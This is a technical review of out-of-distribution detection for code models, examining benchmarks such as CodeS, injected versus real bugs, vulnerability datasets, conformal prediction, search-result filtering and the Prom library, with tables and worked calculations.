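The number of outliers should vary too, for example 25, 250 and 2,500 of each kind. If adding outliers improves detection of the unseen kind as well as the seen kinds, more are worth collecting even when they don't match the shift an operator is worried about. If detection of the unseen kind improves at first and then declines, the detector is becoming too specialised, and a small sample is better. Leaving out one kind also reduces the total number of outliers by a quarter, so some runs should include more of the other three to keep the total the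 same.

The experiment would take 120 training runs, five for each combination of four kinds, three amounts and two languages. Each combination needs repeated runs because a difference of a few points between two trained networks could be due to chance.

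## Do the test shifts resemble those met in use?

Even if COOD+ could detect kinds of outlier absent from its training, the evidence would still come from the four kinds that Yan and colleagues chose, and a company's search engine may receive quite different ones. Three of the four are also computer-generated. Researchers can instead build a test from programs that people wrote, dividing them so that the test programs differ from the training programs in a known way.

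### Five ways to split real programs

Hu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *CodeS*, did this with solutions to programming competitions. Their classifiers predict which competition problem, or task, a program solves. Hu and colleagues collected 200,462 accepted Python solutions to 75 tasks from the competition website AtCoder (Python75). They also used 75,000 Java programs for 250 tasks (Java250-S) and 240,000 Python programs for 800 tasks (Python800-S).

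A task shift leaves some tasks out of training, such as 10 of the 75 in Python75, and uses their solutions as outliers. The other splits all keep every task and divide its solutions. A programmer shift reserves all submissions by randomly chosen programmers for the test. A time shift reserves the newest submissions, which is possible only for Python75 because the other collections have no dates.

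To create a token shift, Hu and colleagues count every token in the solutions to a task. If some tokens occur only or mostly in certain solutions, they put those solutions on one side of the split. To create a syntax-tree shift, they compare the solutions' concrete syntax trees, which record how the parts of a program nest inside each other. The solutions whose trees are farthest on average from those of the other solutions to the same task become outliers. The distance between two trees is the Robinson–Foulds distance, which counts the groupings that occur in one tree but not in the other. As a control, Hu and colleagues also split the programs at random, which produces no shift.

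The table gives the AUROC of four detectors on a small convolutional network (CNN), followed by the network's accuracy on familiar programs and on outliers, all in percent:

| Collection and shift | MSP | ODIN | Mahalanobis | Outlier Exposure | Accuracy, familiar | Accuracy, outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python75, random | 50.16 | 62.83 | 49.07 | 49.64 | 96.91 | 97.01 |
| Python75, task | 91.33 | 61.42 | 70.54 | 61.11 | 96.95 | 0.00 |
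| Python75, programmer | 48.20 | 83.23 | 50.21 | 48.33 | 96.53 | 96.47 |
| Python75, time | 57.90 | 76.80 | 50.00 | 50.22 | 97.51 | 92.64 |
| Python75, token | 82.82 | 71.16 | 56.70 | 52.61 | 97.50 | 61.04 |
| Python75, syntax tree | 77.89 | 70.43 | 57.84 | 57.84 | 96.98 | 71.17 |
| Java250-S, random | 50.06 | 49.69 | 52.25 | 48.12 | 84.23 | 84.43 |
| Java250-S, task | 80.99 | 44.85 | 70.78 | 52.67 | 87.89 | 0.00 |
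| Java250-S, programmer | 53.72 | 49.36 | 46.33 | 49.22 | 85.86 | 82.84 |
| Java250-S, token | 68.65 | 52.28 | 49.47 | 52.63 | 89.01 | 65.85 |
| Java250-S, syntax tree | 60.32 | 41.85 | 50.98 | 51.53 | 86.69 | 75.91 |
| Python800-S, random | 49.67 | 37.63 | 48.55 | 50.00 | 77.91 | 78.40 |
| Python800-S, task | 78.88 | 13.13 | 53.14 | 50.45 | 82.50 | 0.00 |
| Python800-S, programmer | 58.10 | 46.34 | 54.30 | 62.45 | 77.22 | 66.94 |
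| Python800-S, token | 64.47 | 39.24 | 50.52 | 50.00 | 79.27 | 53.83 |
| Python800-S, syntax tree | 49.74 | 48.02 | 48.26 | 50.00 | 77.94 | 77.82 |

Accuracy under a task shift is zero by design, because the correct task is not among the network's possible answers. The other shifts reduce accuracy by widely varying amounts. In Python75, accuracy hardly changes with new programmers, but it falls by about 5 points on the newest submissions and by 36 points under a token shift.

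MSP does best, and in each collection its AUROC is higher for shifts that reduce accuracy more. This is partly arithmetic. If a score gave every correct prediction one value and every wrong prediction a lower one, its AUROC would be 50% plus half the loss in accuracy. For Python75, this would give 52.4% for the time shift and 68.2% for the token shift. MSP reaches 57.90% and 82.82%, so it must also react to programs that the network still classifies correctly but with less confidence.

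The low AUROC on the time shift is a minor failure, since the network still classifies 93% of the newest programs correctly.

Some of the other detectors' values are suspicious. ODIN scores 62.83% on the random split of Python75, where there is nothing to detect, and slightly less on the task shift, where every prediction is wrong. With about 10,000 programs on each side of the random split, chance would rarely move AUROC more than one point from 50%, so ODIN's 83.23% for new programmers in Python75 also deserves little trust. ODIN was designed for photographs and makes a tiny change to each input before scoring it. This may be part of the trouble, because a token can't be changed slightly the way a pixel can.

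Outlier Exposure stays between about 48% and 62% throughout. On Python800-S it gets exactly 50.00% three times, which would happen if it gave every program the same score. Its training may have failed there. Hu and colleagues do not name the outliers it trained on. They conclude that detectors designed for images and text do not carry over to code, but a faulty set-up could also explain the results for Outlier Exposure and ODIN.

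### Larger models lose less

Hu and colleagues also measured how much accuracy other classifiers lose. These are the results for Python75, with accuracy on familiar programs before the slash and on outliers after it:

| Model | Time | Token | Syntax tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 97.51 / 92.64 | 97.50 / 61.04 | 96.98 / 71.17 |
| MLP | 92.35 / 88.13 | 94.13 / 45.28 | 93.53 / 63.45 |
| RoBERTa | 97.92 / 99.28 | 98.28 / 95.02 | 99.47 / 86.65 |
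| CodeBERT | 98.06 / 99.44 | 98.51 / 96.92 | 99.52 / 87.04 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 98.11 / 99.52 | 98.50 / 96.37 | 99.52 / 87.17 |

The MLP is a simple network that ignores the order of the tokens. The last three are pre-trained Transformers, and a token shift lowers their accuracy by only 2 to 3 points here, compared with 7 to 9 in the other two collections. (GraphCodeBERT's values for the token shift in Python800-S are the same as CodeBERT's for the syntax-tree shift, so they are probably a misprint.) All three Transformers are slightly more accurate on the newest Python75 programs than on older ones.

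Hu and colleagues credit the advantage to pre-training on several programming languages. But RoBERTa, which was pre-trained on ordinary text, does almost as well as CodeBERT, so pre-training on code can't be the main reason. The models' tokenizers may also help by breaking unfamiliar names into familiar pieces.

The same programs can therefore be a severe shift for one model and a mild one for another. Hu and colleagues tested the detectors only on the CNN, so their results are hard to apply to COOD and COOD+, which use GraphCodeBERT.

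*CodeS+* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended the benchmark and used pre-trained models. Its new shifts are based on program complexity, measured for example by the number of nodes in the control-flow graph, which maps the orders in which a program's statements can run. Other measures count the nodes or edges of syntax trees and data-flow graphs. The models still lost a significant amount of accuracy, and detectors from other fields still did not carry over to code, so a weakness in one small network does not fully explain the earlier failures.

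Shi and colleagues also tried to repair the damage by fine-tuning the models further. One method, Core-Set, chooses a few new samples that together represent the rest, so that people have to label only those. Such methods brought limited benefits. If they had worked well, an operator could have adapted the model to each shift and would have needed a detector less.

Hajipour, Yu and colleagues, in *SimSCOOD*, likewise simulate shifts along several properties of code. They argue that fine-tuning data rarely cover all the code a model will encounter. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) studies predictors of whether a generated program is correct, changing one thing at a time. In one test, the predictor trains on programs in one language and then judges programs in another. No problem from training reappears in the test, so the predictor cannot succeed by remembering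 a solution. In another test, the predictor trains on solutions to algorithmic puzzles and then judges solutions to practical tasks that call libraries, which is closer to what might happen when a company deploys a model.

### Who would write such an input?

All the outliers in CodeS are programs that someone wrote and submitted, and only their selection is artificial. Yan and colleagues use four kinds of outlier, and only the Stack Overflow pairs share this advantage, although mismatched comments also occur in real repositories.

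People rarely write comments with a fifth of the important words out of place. The closest thing in practice is probably a keyword query such as "java string int convert", where word order hardly matters. A detector trained on shuffled comments might learn to reject such queries. That could be useful, because Xue and colleagues found that search models do badly on short keyword queries, but if that is the goal, real keyword queries would make a better test.

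By the usual definition, a wrong-variable bug is out of distribution if a mutation program injected it, but not if the programmers who wrote the rest of the repository made the mistake. A detector could therefore score well on injected bugs by recognising the mutation program's changes.

Synthetic outliers often contain artefacts, which are clues left by the way they were made. Many comments begin with a capitalised verb such as "Return". If shuffling moves that word, a capital letter ends up in the middle of the sentence, and a classifier could rely on it without learning anything about grammar. Swapping a variable may leave another variable unused, which is a partly genuine clue because a real mistake can have the same effect. Some programs that alter code also reformat it, and the resulting change in spacing would not be a genuine clue. A simple check would be to run correct functions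 through the mutation program without adding a bug and see whether COOD+ rejects them.

Real outliers can contain shortcuts too. Every entry in CodeSearchNet is a complete function, whereas an answer on Stack Overflow may be a single line that calls `Integer.parseInt`. Yan and colleagues matched the lengths of the two groups, which removes length as a clue, but a detector could still separate them by whether the code is a complete function.

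### The pairs that a search engine scores

In the benchmark's out-domain pairs, both the question and the code come from Stack Overflow, so a detector can succeed by recognising either. When someone types a Stack Overflow question into a company's search engine, the engine compares it with the company's own functions, so only the question is unfamiliar and a detector that relies on the code would be useless. COOD+ accepts only 4.30% of the out-domain pairs in Python, but the rate may be higher for pairs in which only the question is unfamiliar.

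Misaligned pairs are also easier to detect in the benchmark than in use, because the benchmark uses random functions, while a search engine returns the most similar function it has. COOD accepts 0.16% of misaligned Python pairs. At this rate, if a company has 10,000 functions and none answers a query, an average of 16 would score above the threshold. For COOD+, which accepts 0.40%, the average would be 40. The accepted functions may cluster around certain queries, so many queries could have none. Even so, a near-perfect score on random pairs does not guarantee that the detector will flag a search with no good answer.

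A better test would use queries that have no correct answer in the collection, run the search, and score each query paired with the top-ranked function.

### Injected bugs and real bugs

The difference between injected and real bugs is the best-measured example of a misleading artificial test. He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022), in *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, trained CuBERT to find misused variables on an equal number of correct functions and functions with an injected bug. The model was almost perfect on a test set made in the same way. When they replaced the injected bugs in the test set with real ones from GitHub, precision, the share of warnings that are right, fell by 7%, and recall fell by 56%. They then added a large amount of correct code, because one estimate puts the ratio of correct programs to buggy ones at about 2,000 to 1, and precision dropped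 to 3%.

To improve this, He and colleagues train the detector in two phases. It starts with about 147,000 injected bugs and the same number of correct functions. It then continues with 626 real bugs among about 119,000 correct functions. They compared this method with several alternatives on 336 real bugs and 61,539 correct functions, with these results in percent:

| Training | Precision | Recall |
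|---|---|---|
| Injected bugs only | 3.43 | 35.42 |
| Real bugs only | 0 | 0 |
| Injected and real bugs in one phase | 5.66 | 24.11 |
| Injected bugs in both phases | 35.59 | 6.25 |
| Injected bugs, then real bugs | 64.79 | 13.69 |

The network trained only on injected bugs found 119 of the 336 real ones, but it raised about 3,500 warnings. After training on injected and then real bugs, it raised 71 warnings, of which 46 were right. Much of the improvement in precision comes from the many correct functions in the second phase, since precision also rises when all the bugs are injected. Using real bugs in that phase roughly doubles both precision and recall. A network trained on real bugs alone never raised a warning, so the injected bugs were useful for training even though they made a poor test.

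He and colleagues then ran the detector on the latest versions of 1,118 repositories, where it raised 427 warnings about variables. Of 100 warnings sampled at random, they judged 50 to be bugs, 10 lesser problems such as unused variables, and 40 false alarms. This roughly matches the precision on their test set, which makes that test set much more believable.

COOD+ catches 94% of misused variables in Python, but the same mutation algorithm produced the bugs for training and testing, so the figure should be compared with CuBERT's near-perfect result before He and colleagues introduced real bugs. Yan and colleagues chose an algorithm designed to make natural bugs, which may help. However, He and colleagues also tested BugLab, a system that learns which bugs to inject. With another type of network, BugLab raised recall on real bugs from 36.31% to 50.60%, but precision stayed at about 1%.

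2P-CuBERT, one of the models Yan and colleagues compared with COOD+, adapts this two-phase method. In the second phase, which should use real bugs, they trained it on their own outliers instead. Their comparison therefore doesn't test the part of the method meant to prepare it for real bugs.

### Real code can also mislead

Even a test made entirely of real code can be far too easy. In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, Li, Bui and colleagues (2025) examined seven public datasets that pair vulnerable functions with their corrected versions. In CVEfixes, 54% of the pairs were repeats of others. In BigVul, after they removed the repeats, 94% of the "vulnerable" functions were identical to their corrected versions apart from spaces and line breaks. A model can do well on such data by memorising its peculiarities.

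Li and colleagues therefore built BenchVul, a test set with 50 vulnerable functions and 50 corrected ones for each of the 25 most dangerous types of weakness, and checked the samples by hand. UniXcoder, trained on BigVul, scored 0.776 on held-out functions from BigVul but 0.519 on BenchVul, which is close to guessing. With CVEfixes as the training set, the score fell from 0.713 to 0.607. With TitanVul, which Li and colleagues had cleaned with the help of language models, the score rose from 0.584 on held-out functions to 0.767 on BenchVul. Choosing among these three training sets by held-out score would have selected BigVul, which gave the lowest score on BenchVul.

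Adding artificial vulnerabilities to TitanVul raised the score on BenchVul to 0.874. The system of language models that wrote these samples also wrote some of BenchVul's, for weaknesses with too few real examples. The two sets share no duplicates, but some of the gain may still come from familiarity with the system's style.

The study also casts doubt on the tests of LEO, which treat one type of weakness as familiar and another as unfamiliar. Those tests rely on DiverseVul's labels. Li and colleagues found that only 43% of these labels matched the current entries in the US National Vulnerability Database, mainly because labels were outdated or missing. Some of LEO's "outliers" may therefore have had the familiar type of weakness.

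Yan and colleagues tested COOD+ only with training and test data from the same sources, the setup that misled researchers here. They acknowledge that their synthetic outliers may not fully reflect real situations and write that "a pilot study with developers is necessary". Such a study could collect developers' queries over a few months and ask them to mark failed searches. It would also show how common each kind of outlier is in practice, which no benchmark with fixed proportions can do.

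### How rare outliers change the result

The proportion of outliers determines how many of a detector's alarms are right. Let b be the share of outliers among all inputs, r the share of outliers that the detector rejects, and f the share of familiar inputs that it rejects. Then

precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b)).

For COOD+ on Python, FPR95 is 4.09%, so r is 95.91% and f is 5%. Among 10,000 inputs, this gives:

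| Outliers | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 7,673 | 100 | 98.7% |
| 1,000 | 959 | 450 | 68.1% |
| 100 | 96 | 495 | 16.2% |
| 5 | 5 | 500 | 1.0% |

With 8,000 outliers, the proportions match those in Yan and colleagues' test set, and almost every alarm is correct. With five outliers in 10,000, which matches the estimate of one buggy program for every 2,000 correct ones, the alarms would be nearly useless. The calculation assumes that COOD+ detects real outliers as well as it detects those in the benchmark.

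Yan and colleagues argue that their equal proportions make a more convincing test than very few outliers would. This is reasonable for AUROC and FPR95, which can be estimated more accurately with many outliers. But Yan and colleagues also write that deployment typically involves few outliers, and in that case the operator also needs to know the precision.

The operator could choose a threshold that rejects fewer familiar inputs. With 100 outliers among 10,000 inputs, if COOD+ rejected only 1% of familiar inputs and still caught 96 outliers, about half of the inputs it rejected would be outliers. But it would catch fewer than 96 at that threshold, and FPR95 doesn't show how many. For rare outliers, it would be more useful to report the share wrongly accepted when the detector accepts 99% or 99.9% of familiar inputs.

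The harm from a false alarm also depends on how the system responds to it. If the search engine withholds results, 495 people get nothing for ordinary queries. If it only adds a note that the results may be poor, the harm is small, although people will probably learn to ignore a note that is usually wrong.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Yan and colleagues also checked COOD+ with conformal prediction, which replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. For a detector, the possible answers are "familiar" and "outlier", so a set can contain either, both or neither.

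The usual procedure needs calibration data, which are inputs with known answers that the detector did not train on. For each input, the procedure measures how badly the detector's output fits the right answer, for example as 1 minus the probability the detector gave that answer. With 199 calibration inputs and a target of 95%, the limit is the 190th smallest of these values. The set for a new input includes every answer whose value is no higher than the limit. If the limit is 0.3 and the detector gives an input a 90% probability of being familiar, "familiar" has a value of 0.1 and "outlier" has 0.9, so the set contains only "familiar". If the limit is 0.6 and the detector gives each answer a probability of 50%, both have a value of 0.5 and the set contains both.

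The guarantee holds if the new input comes from the same mixture of data as the 199 calibration inputs. If one ranks all 200 inputs by how badly the detector's output fits the right answer, the new input is then equally likely to take any place. Its set contains the right answer if it ranks among the lowest 190, which has a probability of 190/200, or 95%.

This works for any detector, but a useless one would often have to include both answers, so smaller sets indicate a better detector. Yan and colleagues report that COOD+ has nearly optimal set sizes at 95% coverage, while MCL with MSP, the best MSP-based method, was still overconfident about outliers.

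However, the 95% is an average over the whole mixture. Suppose that 80% of the calibration inputs are outliers and that the sets contain the right answer for 99% of outliers but only 79% of familiar inputs. Average coverage is then 95%. If only 1% of inputs in use are outliers, coverage falls to about 79%. An operator can avoid this by calibrating separately for familiar inputs and outliers.

Separate calibration does not help with a new kind of outlier. If a company's programmers start writing queries in Portuguese and the detector gives these queries high scores, each set will contain only "familiar", and coverage for them will be 0%. The guarantee requires calibration data like the data met later, but people most need a detector when the data have changed in a way nobody expected.

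Calibrating on familiar inputs alone guarantees only that the detector will reject at most 5% of familiar inputs on average, which is almost the same as the ordinary threshold that accepts 95% of them. It does not guarantee that any outliers will be caught, and the 5% holds only as long as the familiar inputs stay the same. Familiar code can drift too. In CodeS, the CNN became less accurate on new solutions to familiar tasks. An operator would have to recalibrate from time to time with recent inputs that someone had checked were still familiar.

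## Does detection improve the code model's own task?

A detector is useful to a company that runs a code search engine only if rejecting unfamiliar input improves the search results. The detector may reject queries that the engine would have answered well. Training one encoder for both detection and search may also make it worse at search.

### The code-search experiment

Yan and colleagues tested their detectors on the search task with CodeSearchNet's test data. Each comment is a query, and the score is the mean reciprocal rank (mRR), here multiplied by 100. They then replaced 15% of the pairs with outliers, 5% each of out-domain, shuffled-comment and buggy-code pairs. They left out misaligned pairs, which have no correct function to find.

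Next, they removed the outliers in two ways. One used the true labels, which an operator would not have. The other used each detector at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar pairs. Each column below uses its own encoder for the search:

| Test set | GraphCodeBERT | EOE | COOD | COOD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, original | 69.20 | 50.11 | 68.47 | 69.69 |
| Python, 15% outliers | 65.85 | 43.68 | 64.67 | 65.67 |
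| Python, outliers removed by true label | 70.24 | 44.85 | 68.95 | 70.24 |
| Python, filtered by the detector | – | 46.82 | 70.30 | 73.10 |
| Java, original | 69.10 | 46.29 | 68.85 | 69.46 |
| Java, 15% outliers | 64.99 | 37.77 | 64.86 | 64.54 |
| Java, outliers removed by true label | 69.12 | 38.94 | 69.36 | 69.93 |
| Java, filtered by the detector | – | 39.33 | 71.02 | 73.18 |

On the original test sets, COOD and COOD+ score within a point of GraphCodeBERT, which was trained for search alone. One encoder can therefore handle both code search and out-of-distribution detection without a noticeable loss on familiar queries, which is the experiment's most useful result for an operator who wants to avoid a second network.

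EOE starts 19 points lower on Python and 23 points lower on Java because it recasts search as a yes-or-no classification. The trade-off that Yan and colleagues see between detection and search arises only if one network has to do both. An operator could avoid it by running EOE beside an unchanged GraphCodeBERT, which would take more computation.

Removing the outliers by their true labels leaves 85% of the original pairs, which should score about the same as the complete set. They do for the other three models, but EOE's score on Java falls from 46.29 to 38.94. Something other than the outliers must have changed between these two tests.

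The outliers reduce GraphCodeBERT's mRR by 4.8% on Python and 5.9% on Java. We can use this to estimate how well the search handles the outliers themselves. If the familiar pairs still average 70.24 when outliers are present, the outliers' average o satisfies

0.85 × 70.24 + 0.15 × o = 65.85,

which gives o ≈ 41. The result for Java is 42. These are rough figures, because adding outliers also changes the functions that compete with the correct one. Still, an mRR of 41 is what one would get if the correct function usually came second or third, so many of these outliers are queries that the engine can handle.

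By this estimate, outliers of these kinds would lower the average by about 0.3 points if they made up 1% of the queries, and even a perfect filter could recover no more than that.

### A filter that uses the answer

Filtering with COOD+ brings mRR to 73.10 on Python and 73.18 on Java. Yan and colleagues conclude that their detectors recover the loss caused by the outliers and improve on the original results.

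Strangely, however, COOD+ does better with its own filter than with a perfect one. Removing the outliers by their true labels, as a perfect filter would, gives 70.24 on Python, and COOD+'s own filter gives 2.86 points more. A perfect filter already removes every outlier, so the extra points probably come from rejecting the 5% of familiar pairs that COOD+ mistakes for outliers.

COOD is an even clearer case. In the detection tests, it accepted on average 76% of these three kinds of outlier in Python and 74% in Java. Its filter therefore leaves most of the outliers in the test set, yet mRR rises above the value for a test set with no outliers.

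The ID score explains this. The similarity s(i, i) between comment i and its own function also decides where that function ranks in the search:

rank(i) = 1 + the number of other functions j with s(i, j) > s(i, i).

If s(i, i) is low, the pair looks unfamiliar and many other functions are likely to rank above the correct one. The filter therefore tends to remove the queries on which the search fails. COOD+ also uses its classifier's probability, but the classifier also takes the correct function's vector as input.

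Suppose there are ten queries, all of them familiar. The correct function comes first for six of them, second for two, tenth for one and hundredth for one. The mRR is

(6 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.01) / 10 = 0.711.

Dropping the last query raises it to 7.10/9 = 0.789, although the search engine has not changed and there was no outlier to remove.

We can estimate how badly the search did on the familiar pairs that COOD+ rejected. If we ignore the few accepted outliers, the average score x for the rejected 5% satisfies 0.95 × 73.10 + 0.05 × x = 70.24, so x ≈ 16, compared with 70 for all familiar pairs.

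The figures for COOD suggest that there is another effect. Rejecting 5% of the familiar pairs and 24% of the outliers removes about 7.9% of the Python test set. Even if every rejected pair had a reciprocal rank of zero, removing them could raise mRR only from 64.67 to 64.67/0.921 = 70.2. The reported mRR is slightly above this limit, at 70.30, and on Java it is 71.02 against a limit of 70.6. Perhaps the evaluation also removed the functions in rejected pairs from the pool of candidates, or left the accepted outliers out of the score. Either would make the filtered test easier.

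An operator could not use the filter from this experiment on live queries, because nobody knows the correct function beforehand. The search engine can instead compute the similarity between the query and its top-ranked function, but that function may be the wrong one. Its similarity is at least as high as that of the correct function, so a failed search can look normal.

The same filter could be used where both halves of a pair are known, for example to clean a collection of comment–code pairs before training. Yan and colleagues also suggest running it before defect detection or clone detection (deciding whether two pieces of code do the same thing), where the score would not depend on the correct answer. They have not tried this, because existing datasets for both tasks typically lack comments.

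### Poor pairs or hard queries?

Yan and colleagues also suggest that the results improve because their detectors probably remove low-quality pairs that resemble outliers. This is plausible, and removing such pairs can make the test fairer, since no search engine can find a function from a comment like "see above". However, a good comment on an unusual function can also have a low similarity, and its author would want the search to find the function.

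Human ratings could separate the two explanations. Programmers would rate the comments from familiar pairs that COOD+ rejected and from accepted pairs whose functions ranked equally low, without knowing which were rejected. If the rejected comments are worse, the detector is filtering out poor comments, but if they are equally good, it has mostly removed hard queries.

Another control would keep the filter and change the search engine. The GraphCodeBERT column has no entry for the filtered test sets because that model has no detector, but it could have ranked the queries that COOD+ accepted. A search engine that counts shared keywords would be better, since it is less likely to fail on the same queries as COOD+. If its mRR also rises by about three points, the rejected pairs are probably poor or hard for any engine. Otherwise, the filter mainly removes COOD+'s own failures.

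Neither control would show whether an operator benefits from the filter. A test of that would have to make the filter score each query with the function that the engine ranked first, whether or not that function is correct. It should also compare the filter with a simple rule, such as rejecting queries whose top similarity in an ordinary search model is low.

### What a rejected query costs

mRR over the accepted queries ignores everyone whose query was rejected. Using the error rates from the detection tests, COOD+ would accept 95% of the familiar Python queries and about 6% of the outliers, or 82% of all queries. If each rejected query counts as zero, the average over all queries is 0.82 × 73.10 ≈ 60, which is lower than the 65.67 without a filter.

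This treats a rejection as being just as bad as a useless result, which is too harsh if wrong results do real harm. Suppose that a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs c and a rejection is worth 0. If the model is right with probability p, answering is worth p − (1 − p)c on average, so the system should answer whenever

p > c/(1 + c).

A programmer can usually dismiss an irrelevant search result within seconds. If c is 0.1, a search engine should show its results as long as the chance of a correct answer is above 9%. For a tool that changes code without review, c should be higher. If c is 9, the tool should act only if it is more than 90% likely to be right.

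Familiarity does not appear in this rule. It matters only through p, which is a reason to estimate p directly.

### The method-naming case study

Bui reports a much larger improvement on another task, predicting a Java method's name from its body. The test methods come from separate projects, such as Wildfly and Gradle, so many of them could be unfamiliar. Using a TreeCaps network trained with the energy-bounded loss, Bui rejected every test method with an energy above −15.82, which removed 64% of them. On the rest, the F1 score, which falls when a predicted name has wrong or missing words, rose from 39.86% to 74.38%. Removing the same share at random raised it to only 44.34%.

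This filter computes the energy from the method's body alone. Unlike COOD's filter, it does not use the correct answer, so an operator could apply it to live input. However, Bui chose the threshold on the test samples, which may make the result slightly better than it would be on new methods.

The baseline of 39.86% appears to be wrong. In Bui's table of results, that score belongs to a different network, TBCNN, while TreeCaps trained with the energy-bounded loss has an F1 of 47.01%. With that baseline, the improvement would be 27 points instead of 35. Random removal should leave the score almost unchanged in a large test set, but its score of 44.34% is 4.5 points above 39.86% and 2.7 points below 47.01%.

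The rejection of 64% of familiar methods is even harder to reconcile with Bui's detection results. Bui chose the threshold that maximises the share of outliers caught minus the share of familiar methods rejected. For the same network and task, Bui reports that catching 95% of outliers means rejecting 5.34% of familiar methods, a difference of 89.66 points. The chosen threshold must match or exceed that difference, so even if it caught every outlier, it could reject at most 10.34% of familiar methods. Bui may have chosen the threshold on different samples, or the figures may come from different training runs.

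Bui also withdrew the preprint over flaws in its experiments, so the size of the improvement deserves little trust. Some improvement is plausible, because a network is probably right more often when the energy is low. But rejecting uncertain predictions would improve the average on familiar code too, so the result may have little to do with distribution shift.

### Predicting errors instead of unfamiliarity

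An error predictor estimates the probability that the model's answer is wrong, regardless of where the input came from. It should accept an unfamiliar input that the model handles correctly and reject a familiar input that the model gets wrong, whereas an OOD detector should do the opposite in both cases.

Code models often handle unfamiliar inputs correctly and often fail on familiar ones. In the CodeS benchmark, GraphCodeBERT classified 99.5% of the newest Python75 programs correctly, so if a detector had rejected all of them as new, almost all the rejected answers would have been correct. In the search experiment, mRR is only about 70 even without outliers, so the model fails on many familiar queries.

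Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, examine how often popular detectors confuse label uncertainty with out-of-distribution input. Scores such as maximum softmax probability measure label uncertainty, which is doubt about which of the known classes is correct. OOD detection requires determining whether the input comes from another distribution.

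Li and colleagues show that image classifiers can be uncertain about familiar inputs and confident about outliers. Some familiar photographs contain objects from several classes, so low confidence is reasonable. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with outliers, AUROC fell to about 60%. Across 14 networks, detection scores based on the classifier's outputs accepted more than 60% of outliers as familiar, on average, at the usual threshold.

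Distances between feature vectors do not solve the problem, because a network may never learn the features that would reveal an outlier. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. With dogs as the outliers, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 53.7%. Training did not require the network to learn how cats differ from dogs, so their vectors overlap. A classifier of C programs has the same weakness if the features that separate unfamiliar programs from familiar ones do not help it tell the known classes apart.

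These failures need not matter to an operator, as an example from natural language shows. BART, a language model, learned to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When uncertainty scores were used to detect unfamiliar examples, more than 95% of those from another dataset, SNLI, passed as familiar. This is a very poor result for OOD detection. But SNLI uses the same three-way task, so the model may well have answered many of its examples correctly, and rejecting them all would have been a mistake.

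Li and colleagues call for methods that directly estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution, rather than for predicting errors instead. They also advise deciding first whether a model should detect a shift or perform well despite it, because training for one can harm the other. In their experiment, outlier exposure made an image classifier more than 10% less accurate on altered versions of familiar images.

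COOD+ may have a mild form of this problem, because its loss also lowers the similarity between an outlier's function and the correct comment. Repeating the estimate above for Java gives the outliers an mRR of about 34 with COOD+, compared with 42 for GraphCodeBERT. On Python the gap is only about one point, so the effect could be chance. If it is real, training the detector makes the engine worse at answering the queries that the detector is supposed to reject. This does no harm when the detector rejects those queries, but it matters if the operator only attaches a warning.

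An error predictor has to learn from cases where somebody knows whether the model was right, and those cases are usually familiar. Predictions with 90% confidence may be right 90% of the time on familiar code but half the time on code from a new library. An error predictor calibrated on the familiar code would still give 90% for the new library. Information about familiarity can correct this, so the most sensible approach is probably to use it as one input to the estimate of p.

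### How Prom flags unreliable predictions

Wang, Lenihan and Wang (2025) take roughly this approach in *Enhancing Deployment-Time Predictive Model Robustness for Code Analysis and Optimization*. Their software library, Prom, runs beside a trained model and suggests whether to accept each prediction. It is designed to catch wrong predictions using an input's distance from known data.

Their motivating example is a vulnerability detector called Vulde, which they trained on code from 2012 to 2014. Its F1 score was above 0.8 on test code from the same years but below 0.3 on later code. One reason is that the same weakness can take new forms. For example, a "double free" releases the same memory twice. In a case from 2012, the two releases are a few lines apart in one function, while in one from 2023, the error occurs only if two threads call the same routine at once.

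Prom uses conformal prediction and sets aside a tenth of the training data, up to 1,000 samples, for calibration. Each sample gets a value for how badly the model's output fits the known answer. When a new input arrives, Prom selects the half of the calibration samples whose feature vectors are closest, or all of them if there are fewer than 200. It then multiplies each sample's value aᵢ by a weight that falls with distance:

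wᵢ = exp(−‖vᵢ − v‖²/τ),

where v is the new input's vector, vᵢ is the calibration sample's and τ is 500 by default. The input's credibility is the share of selected samples with the predicted label whose weighted value is at least as high as the input's own.

Suppose the new input has a value of 0.2 and a calibration sample has 0.4. Without the weight, the sample fits the model worse than the input does, which makes the input look ordinary. If the squared distance between them is 500, the weight reduces 0.4 to 0.15, and the sample no longer raises the input's credibility. An input far from all the calibration samples therefore gets a low credibility even if the model's confidence in its answer is fairly high.

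Prom also calculates a confidence score from n, the number of answers that remain plausible:

confidence = exp(−(n − 1)²/18).

Confidence is 1 for a single plausible answer and 0.41 for five. Prom flags an input if both credibility and confidence fall below a threshold, 0.9 by default. It repeats the procedure with four ways of measuring the misfit and takes a majority vote. The defaults as printed can't work for a model with only two possible answers. Such a model can have only 0, 1 or 2 plausible answers, so confidence is never below 0.946 and Prom would never flag anything. Wang and colleagues must have used other settings for these models, and Prom includes an automatic search for them.

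They tested Prom with 13 models on five tasks. Most of these tasks are about making programs run faster:

| Task | What the model predicts | What changes after training |
|---|---|---|
| Thread coarsening | How much work each GPU thread should do | Programs come from an unseen benchmark suite |
| Loop vectorisation | How to process a loop's steps in groups | Loops come from 4 unseen benchmarks, after training on 14 |
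| Device mapping | Whether a program runs faster on a CPU or a GPU | Programs come from an unseen benchmark suite |
| Vulnerability detection | Whether a C function is vulnerable | Code dates from 2021–2023, after training on 2013–2020 |
| Code generation for neural networks | How fast a version of the code will run | The code runs other sizes of the language model BERT |

For the tasks about speed, a prediction counts as wrong if it is at least 20% off from the best possible choice or, in the last task, from the real running time. On average, Prom caught 96.2% of wrong predictions, and 86.0% of its alarms were correct.

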